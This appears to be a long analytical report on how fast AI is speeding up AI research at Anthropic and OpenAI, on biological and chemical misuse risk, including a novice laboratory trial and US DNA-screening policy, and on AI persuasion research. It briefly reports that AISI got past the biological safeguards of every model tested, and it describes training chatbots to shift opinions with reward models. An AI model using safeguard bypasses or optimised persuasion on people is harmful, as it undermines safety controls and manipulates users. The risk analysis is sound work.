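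The agents in OpenAI's report of 18 November 2026 have uneven skills. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring runs, 35% for launching training runs and 25% for writing code to run and serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories between August and October, which were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Infrastructure would probably come first if checkability alone determined success, but the tasks also differ in length and difficulty, and a model can't easily practise on a company's private systems.

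The most valuable ideas at OpenAI still come mainly from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another had the main idea without Codex but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

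Some of the researchers said agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. These are recollections from a few interviews, but they describe a change between two models released about two months apart.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study covers Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team from METR investigated whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, and data on computing power, staff and spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic refused a few of the team's requests for data. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic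 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change.

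METR's broader judgement also draws on non-public evidence. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Part of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that METR included three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7.

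The estimate depends even more on the choice of method than on the choice of models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The drop suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

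OpenAI's figures also point to a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the leading models OpenAI tracks have gained 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The increase is only 17%. The two periods overlap, which would hide part of any acceleration, and Anthropic uses its own version of the index. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace because one company has.

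All of these figures come from tasks that a program or a language model can grade. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast at those tasks but no faster at messy work, the index would still rise twice as fast. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high. It also gives reasons the estimate may be too low, including evidence that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

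Outsiders can't see most of the key evidence, because Anthropic redacted it from the full report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but without the redacted evidence the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the hardest part of the question, which is how much of the acceleration AI caused.

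### What AI contributed

METR estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers the figure very uncertain. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

The 80% refers to the increase in pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. AI's part of that is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. The old pace already included some help from AI, since programmers were using it well before October 2025, so the speed-up would be larger compared with a company that used no AI.

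In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% figure. Research needs people or agents to think of ideas and write code, and computing power to test the ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below 50% once these extra chips count as a separate cause.

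He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Labour here includes work by agents. Progress doubles if labour and computing power both double, but rises by a factor of about 1.46 if only labour doubles. When labour and computing power grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion.

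| Total pace compared with before October 2025 | Pace due to AI if its share is 80% | Pace due to AI if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (other companies' models included) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (METR's central estimate) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 (high end of METR's interval) | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Tadepalli's argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, and the redactions make it hard to check how much computing power the company actually added for experiments. If better agents were the reason to buy the extra chips, some of the chips' effect should arguably be attributed to AI. Distinguishing the effect of chips from that of AI is still useful for policy, because if chips for experiments drive much of the acceleration, a government could slow it by limiting them. Tadepalli thinks his result favours this kind of regulation.

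### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The size of AI's contribution matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Naam describes as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. METR's central estimate is that AI has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, but the high end of the interval is above two. Total acceleration from all causes is close to two.

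Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thinks the company has already crossed the threshold, according to comments reproduced by thezvi. A separate METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger is high.

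McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though exactly how much is hard to say. In a 5 November statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its policy. That analysis will need to explain how Anthropic separates AI's contribution from the effects of other changes if it is to be useful.

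### Why code volume and staff surveys mislead

The amount of code a company writes and how productive its staff feel can both rise far faster than the speed of its research, though people often treat them as measures of that speed.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized a different staff survey for its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

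Researchers can overstate how much AI speeds up their work even when they report their time savings accurately. A researcher might use an agent to build a chart in one hour that would have taken her 12 hours by hand. She could truthfully report a twelvefold speedup, but without AI she might have decided the chart wasn't worth making.

Research also needs computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, even a true twelvefold increase in labour would speed up software progress only about 3.9-fold if computing power stayed the same. A 1.7-fold speedup in software progress would take about 2.6 times as much labour. The real increase in labour is probably higher, because part of the progress in Anthropic's index comes from larger training runs, which researchers' productivity doesn't directly affect.

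Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own opinion, estimates that coding agents more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers under every economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). The estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before. If agents use twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code represents only a fourfold increase in work done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

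OpenAI took a better approach by asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, losing 40% of labour cuts progress by about a quarter, so agents worth that sacrifice speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3. The answer for computing power implies a factor of about 1.2. The trades were hypothetical, and the two factors would match if the formula and the answers were exact. But both factors are much closer to METR's estimate than to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, probably because the questions made people think about what the agents were worth to a whole team.

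Spending on agents is no better a measure of progress. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Time spent on failed attempts adds as much to these figures as time spent on successful ones. OpenAI said in September that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures.

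### Benchmarks and everyday research work

Success on the tasks that researchers actually assign is a more relevant measure. From March to October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. The rise overstates the models' improvement if staff learned to avoid jobs that agents do badly, and understates it if they started assigning harder ones.

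Naam uses figures of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares them with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. For the leading models on 1 September, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work and about 9 minutes in Google's. The extrapolated horizon is therefore 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

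OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two rates for each month, and treating the tasks as typically 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives these estimates:

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Task length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

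The estimates at 80% success lie far outside the data, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, the 16-minute estimate is close to what Naam's comparison implies, and the slow growth supports his claim that OpenAI's internal horizon is falling further behind the forecasts. But at 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on benchmarks.

Both growth rates can be right because agents' reliability is improving more slowly than their ability to complete long tasks some of the time. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to a researcher who can quickly see whether it worked, but much less useful to a company that wants to leave it alone for a week. TechRadar reports that work agents present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and that checking reduces the benefit even when the agent eventually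 succeeds.

The 80% standard is also harder to meet on real work because some assigned tasks may be impossible, for example when the agent lacks permission to open a file. Naam discusses this objection himself. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Benchmark designers can remove such tasks, so the gap between benchmark and workplace results reflects conditions in the workplace as well as the skill of the models.

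Naam argues persuasively that AI can't yet carry out long research projects unattended. This is consistent with METR's finding, because METR learned at Anthropic that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people. But a forecast of fully automated research depends on AI being more reliable than OpenAI's figures suggest it is.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

METR, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, saw some signs that AI working on its own will soon contribute more to Anthropic's research. Benjamin Todd, also quoted there, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

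The extrapolation is risky because the easiest work to hand over was probably handed over first. If choosing directions and interpreting results make up most of what remains, the trend could slow well before full automation. Claude could also lead more of the work without research getting any faster.

If AI does speed up research, the better AI that results can speed up research again. Whether this feedback loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose each generation of models doubles a company's rate of research, but each takes 1.5 times as much research to develop as the one before. If the first generation takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third about seven. If each generation instead takes three times as much research as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though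 the AI keeps getting better.

Whether research keeps accelerating can depend on computing power. If each generation doubles the labour but the company can't add chips for experiments, Greenblatt's formula gives a research speedup of 1.46 times. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second would then take 12.3 months instead of nine, and the acceleration would disappear.

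METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Even if METR is right, progress could continue for a year without accelerating.

OpenAI credits automation with only part of its fast pretraining gains in 2026, but expects AI to contribute more. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. He reasons that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that AI may find them quickly once it is good enough, as it found solutions to open problems in mathematics. Such advances could improve models well beyond mathematics and code, because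 pretraining is also where models learn most of the facts needed for biological and chemical work.

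## Estimating biological and chemical misuse risk

Making a biological or chemical weapon depends more on recalled facts and physical work than the other threats. If models' broad knowledge stopped growing while they practised mathematics and code, this risk should have grown slowly. Results from real laboratory work in 2025 fit that prediction, but models' scores on written tests rose from below expert level to far above it during the years when OpenAI's base models barely improved.

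### Knowledge, planning, skilled hands and materials

Growing orchids from seed is harmless, but it makes the same kinds of demands as a lot of laboratory work. The grower has to know facts, such as which nutrients the seedlings need. She has to plan the steps in a sensible order and work out what went wrong if the seedlings turn brown. She also needs skilled hands, because one careless movement can let mould into the flask. Finally, she needs seeds, other materials and a clean place to work.

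A chatbot can supply the facts and much of the planning and troubleshooting. It can help a user with manual skills only indirectly, by describing a movement or commenting on a photograph. It can suggest a seed merchant but can't make the merchant accept the user's order.

A plateau in pretraining would mainly hold back recalled knowledge. Planning and troubleshooting also depend on reasoning, which kept improving through 2024 and 2025. Hands-on skill and access to materials depend on the person and the outside world, so they limit the risk whether or not the model's knowledge grows.

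People disagree about how strong those last two limits are. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that existing models could already guide motivated users through developing a biological weapon. Sceptics reply that someone with no laboratory experience will fail at the practical work however good the instructions are.

### Why the risk can grow without new knowledge

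Many of the relevant facts are in textbooks and scientific papers, which were probably in models' training data. A model can retain two facts and still fail to connect them. For example, it might correctly state that a nutrient solution turns acidic over time and that acid kills seedlings, but not suggest acidity when asked why seedlings died. Later training in reasoning through problems can enable the model to make the connection without adding new facts. Search tools can find facts the model didn't retain, and specialist software can do calculations it would get wrong by itself.

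UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, shows roughly how much performance improved. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, covering experiment design, interpretation of results, laboratory technique and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology. The best model of 2022 scored about 40% lower, or roughly 23%, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than the experts, or roughly 61%. Models first passed the biologists at the start of 2024, and their chemistry scores were catching up quickly.

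These gains came while OpenAI's base models were barely improving at predicting code. OpenAI's figures cover only code and one company, so models' knowledge of biology may have kept growing, or models may have become better at using the knowledge they already had. AISI's questions mix recall with reasoning, so the scores can't separate the two explanations.

Missing knowledge could still limit models where information is hard to find, such as practical tricks that nobody has written down. Developers can also create gaps on purpose by leaving certain harmful sources out of the training data. AISI reports early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, though it is unclear how precise the method can be. A model with a search tool could recover some of what its developer left out, so the method should work best for information that isn't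 easy to look up.

### From written tests to advice for beginners

Models also do well on questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, while the best systems scored about 83%. In mid-2025 a model beat experts for the first time at diagnosing problems from images of laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026).

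By August 2026, many such tests had become too easy to be useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) statistically estimated the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model, and found that many tasks no longer distinguish one model from another. On the tasks that still do, recent gains were concentrated in difficult ones that researchers think are relevant to real risks. Progress therefore continued beyond the period AISI covered.

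A model's own score doesn't measure how much it helps a person. AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan, some using leading models and others using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance of success rose by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

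Beginners gain much less from AI when they have to do the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than beginners with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The review also reports that in a real laboratory, AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly increase the number of tasks that beginners completed.

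### The laboratory trial

The laboratory result comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters turned off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to produce a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

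The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
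| All three core tasks, estimated from pooled data | | | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| A typical task, estimated from pooled data | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Nine successes are too few to measure the effect of AI precisely. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the group's success rate would have been 7.8% and AI would have appeared to help. Active Site, which ran the trial, also notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The success rate is low because the probability of completing all three tasks is the product of the probabilities of completing each, as in the chain formula.

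Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A 90% chance would require roughly 450 to 500 people in each group. The result is therefore compatible both with AI being useless to these beginners and with AI making them twice as likely to succeed.

The result does rule out the very large effect that specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted, with success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, and getting only four successes by chance would be almost impossible.

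Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave the estimate of 1.42 for a typical task and a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all with such a task. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. The model directly estimates the effect on the whole sequence as only 1.32, and multiplying 1.42 by itself three times would overstate it.

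AI helped more with getting started. People who had it got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But people who used AI more heavily did no better at that task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By contrast, AISI reports that in its internal studies, beginners who consulted a model more were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Neither pattern shows whether heavier use affects success, because a determined person may both ask more questions and persist longer in the lab.

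Even a factor of 2.62, the top of the interval, would be the combined effect of all AI progress up to mid-2025. AISI's cyber time horizon, which doubles every 4.7 months, grows by that factor in less than seven months. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures success rates and the second measures task length, but it fits the prediction that this threat grew more slowly than cyber offence.

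Unlike a real attacker, participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But a real attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and might already have training. According to the post published by METR, trials with experts are much harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

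### Bad advice or unskilled hands

A reanalysis from November 2026 weakens the view, held by some, that the trial proved hands-on skill is the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied participants' notebooks and conversations with the models as part of a project by the research groups SecureBio and RAND. They looked closely at one of the core tasks, which required participants to make some design choices at a computer before starting the physical work.

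Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had started their last attempt with a plan that could work. The original analysis counted 56 as having made the first of those choices correctly, but many of them had requested several alternatives, including wrong ones, and then used a wrong one. Twelve people completed the task, so the original count implied a 21% success rate in the lab work and suggested that most of the failures happened there. Using 29 instead gives a success rate of 41%.

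If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the plan right may have been more careful workers. The task was also only one of three that participants had to complete.

Models are likely to improve quickly at this kind of design work, because software can check much of it without an experiment. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and handle badly worded questions better. They expect new trials could find larger benefits. The trial's figures are therefore a baseline for mid-2025 and a poor estimate of what a beginner could do with a late-2026 model. If advice stops being the main limit, the 41% suggests that beginners' lack of practical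 skill would still cause many failures.

It is hard to run new trials as often as companies release new models. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR's post proposes a trial about every six months, with cheaper written tests in between. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is relatively inexpensive once the participants have been recruited.

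### Why models can't easily practise laboratory work

Cells take days to grow, so a model cannot practice laboratory work on the scale of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts. If each attempt were a one-week experiment and a laboratory could run 1,000 at a time, that many attempts would take more than a century.

The results are also harder to learn from, because an experiment can fail due to a bad plan, a contaminated bottle or a clumsy movement. If a model's good plan fails because somebody spilled a sample, the training penalizes the plan. Repeating each experiment several times would average out such accidents, but it would also cost several times as much.

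Developers can get faster feedback by having an AI judge score written plans against a rubric, as AISI does on a ten-point scale. AISI had some of the plans carried out in a laboratory to confirm that the scores were valid. A developer could train a model on such scores, with the usual risk that it learns to score well without writing better plans.

Models could also learn laboratory work in simulation. *Words to World* (2026), which tests models in simulated physical settings, includes an automated biology laboratory. The model looks at camera images and chooses one operation at a time, while a program checks each choice against rules about volumes, contamination and the order in which devices may run. A model could practise this millions of times and get much better at directing laboratory robots. But a simulator can only reproduce what its designers understand, and much of the difficulty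 of biology comes from living material behaving unexpectedly.

Real automated laboratories would provide better feedback. In March 2026 the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks opened a service that prices an experiment from a plain-language description and runs it on machines, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. Such services could shorten the wait between experiments and reduce the need for hands-on skill. But the operator would also see what each customer was trying to do and could refuse. These services have had little effect so far, judging by a spring 2026 survey that R&D World cites. Of 300 industry leaders, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and only 1% in laboratory work.

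### How developers rate their models

Under its policy, OpenAI rates a model as High in biology and chemistry if it could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known threat. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the product met the definition. Hong and colleagues' trial had started three weeks earlier.

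Anthropic has one threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In 2026 it concluded that its models had reached only the lower one. According to its June documentation for Claude Mythos 5, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. This fits the expectation that people who already have training and equipment gain the most. However, Anthropic is judging its own product, and the public can't see all of the evidence.

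These ratings are consistent with the trial. Anthropic rated newer models than those in the trial, and both companies have reason to act before they are certain, because underestimating the risk could be disastrous. A rating of High in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that beginners could build a weapon that year.

The ratings concern what models can do without safeguards, and companies defend this area more heavily than most. But AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to find a method that worked on a wide range of forbidden biological requests for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A beginner would probably need far longer. Safeguards offer little protection on open-weight models, which AISI estimated were four to eight months behind closed models in general. If that holds for biology, open models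 as good as those in the trial were available by early 2026.

### A small probability of a very large harm

Slow growth is less reassuring here than it would be for most crimes, because a single success could be catastrophic. For example, an attack that would kill ten million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, the expected toll would rise by 400, even though the attack would still almost certainly not happen. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. How much weight to give such rare events is a question for the ranking of risks.

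AI can also change how many people try. The trial could not measure this because everyone in it had agreed to take part. AI helped beginners in the trial get started, which matters more than the similar completion rates suggest, because more attempts raise the chance that one succeeds, even though most would still fail.

Chemical weapons can kill many people, but unlike the worst biological agents, they don't spread from person to person, so the harm is limited by how much an attacker can make and deliver. There is also less evidence on chemistry than on biology. AISI's question tests cover chemistry, but Hong and colleagues tested only biology.

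### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends as text. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins and checks who the customer is. This screening is the main barrier outside the models themselves, and it applies to obtaining the materials, a step that the trial left out. It doesn't guard against chemical weapons, which don't require DNA.

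Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The Biden administration later made it a condition of federal research funding, and a 2025 order by President Trump left its future uncertain. The White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. It takes full effect in October 2027.

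*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software, whereas the earlier system relied on suppliers' own assurances. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory, must block any job that approved software hasn't authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

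Reporting makes screening a better barrier than its error rate alone suggests, because a rejected buyer's name and address may reach the authorities. By contrast, an intruder who fails to break into one computer network can usually try another.

The policy's biggest gap is that it applies only to people who take federal money, and a lone attacker probably doesn't. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone. Those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they compete with firms that do.

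王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays the views of three American researchers, as reported in the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder but finds some key wording vague and sees a weakness in the minimum length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that organisms can be altered without ordering new DNA.

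Congress could close the largest gap by requiring all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to impose this requirement, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the bill with a similar one in the House, and reports that major American suppliers support a rule for the whole market.

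A national law would still not cover foreign suppliers that don't sell to Americans. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that access to the American market could lead many foreign companies to adopt the same standards without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would limit the harm from a pandemic, whether natural or deliberate.

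## Estimating risk from AI persuasion

An AI needs only a willing listener to change someone's mind, with no laboratory or materials. In experiments that ended in May 2026, AI did better than champion debaters in single typed conversations. This contradicts the common assumption that AI will be slow to master persuasion because it looks like a soft skill. In real campaigns, AI persuasion seems to have had little effect so far, mainly because few people stay to talk.

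### Persuasion as a training reward

Persuasion is partly checkable. A researcher can ask people how strongly they agree with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, let them chat with a model and then ask again. A training program could use the change in score as a reward. Donations and clicks are also easy to count, though a click shows only that a message got someone's attention.

This check is slow and costs money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, or about £2.80 each. At that price, holding one conversation for each of the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training would cost about £15 million. A large company could afford that, but it would struggle to find enough people.

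Noise is a bigger obstacle, because how far someone's opinion moves depends on their mood and earlier views as well as on the model's arguments. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points and one style of argument shifts opinion two points more on average than another. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 1,600 conversations with each style, while a unit test gives a clear answer in one run. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026), a program trained to predict changes of mind explained only about 6% of the variation.

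Even a weak signal can help make a chatbot more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how far a reply will shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

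Training open models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that imitation did increase attitude change, by 73%, but the comparison was with a model trained only on conspiracy material. It isn't yet clear which method works best.

Developers can also train models to persuade simulated listeners, which are fast and cheap. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a small model better at persuading another model. The small model also got better at persuading two listener models it had not trained with, though it remained less persuasive than leading models.

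### What persuasion did while pretraining was flat

The large studies of what makes a model persuasive tested models from before 2026, so they mostly cover the years when OpenAI's base models barely improved. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages on American political issues, written by 24 models, on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better only because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which many smaller models could do too.

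Conversation leaves more room for improvement. In the 2025 study, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. The study also measured how much various changes to the models or their instructions increased persuasion.

| Change | Added effect on opinion (points out of 100) |
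|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (leading companies' models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between them to later training. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a gain of 3.5 points from size alone would take about 160 times as much. GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points and the newer GPT-4o by 11.8, although GPT-4.5 had a much better base model according to OpenAI's figures.

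Models can therefore become more persuasive even when pretraining plateaus. But outsiders can't see how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show whether practice in mathematics or code helped.

It is much harder to say how fast persuasion is improving. Its effect on opinion can't keep doubling like a time horizon, because the opinion scale stops at 100. In the first two experiments of the 2026 study, AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points, but those experiments used different issues and a different control group from the 2025 study, and they pooled several models. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) judges that people understand AI's persuasive ability substantially less well than its ability in cybersecurity or mathematics.

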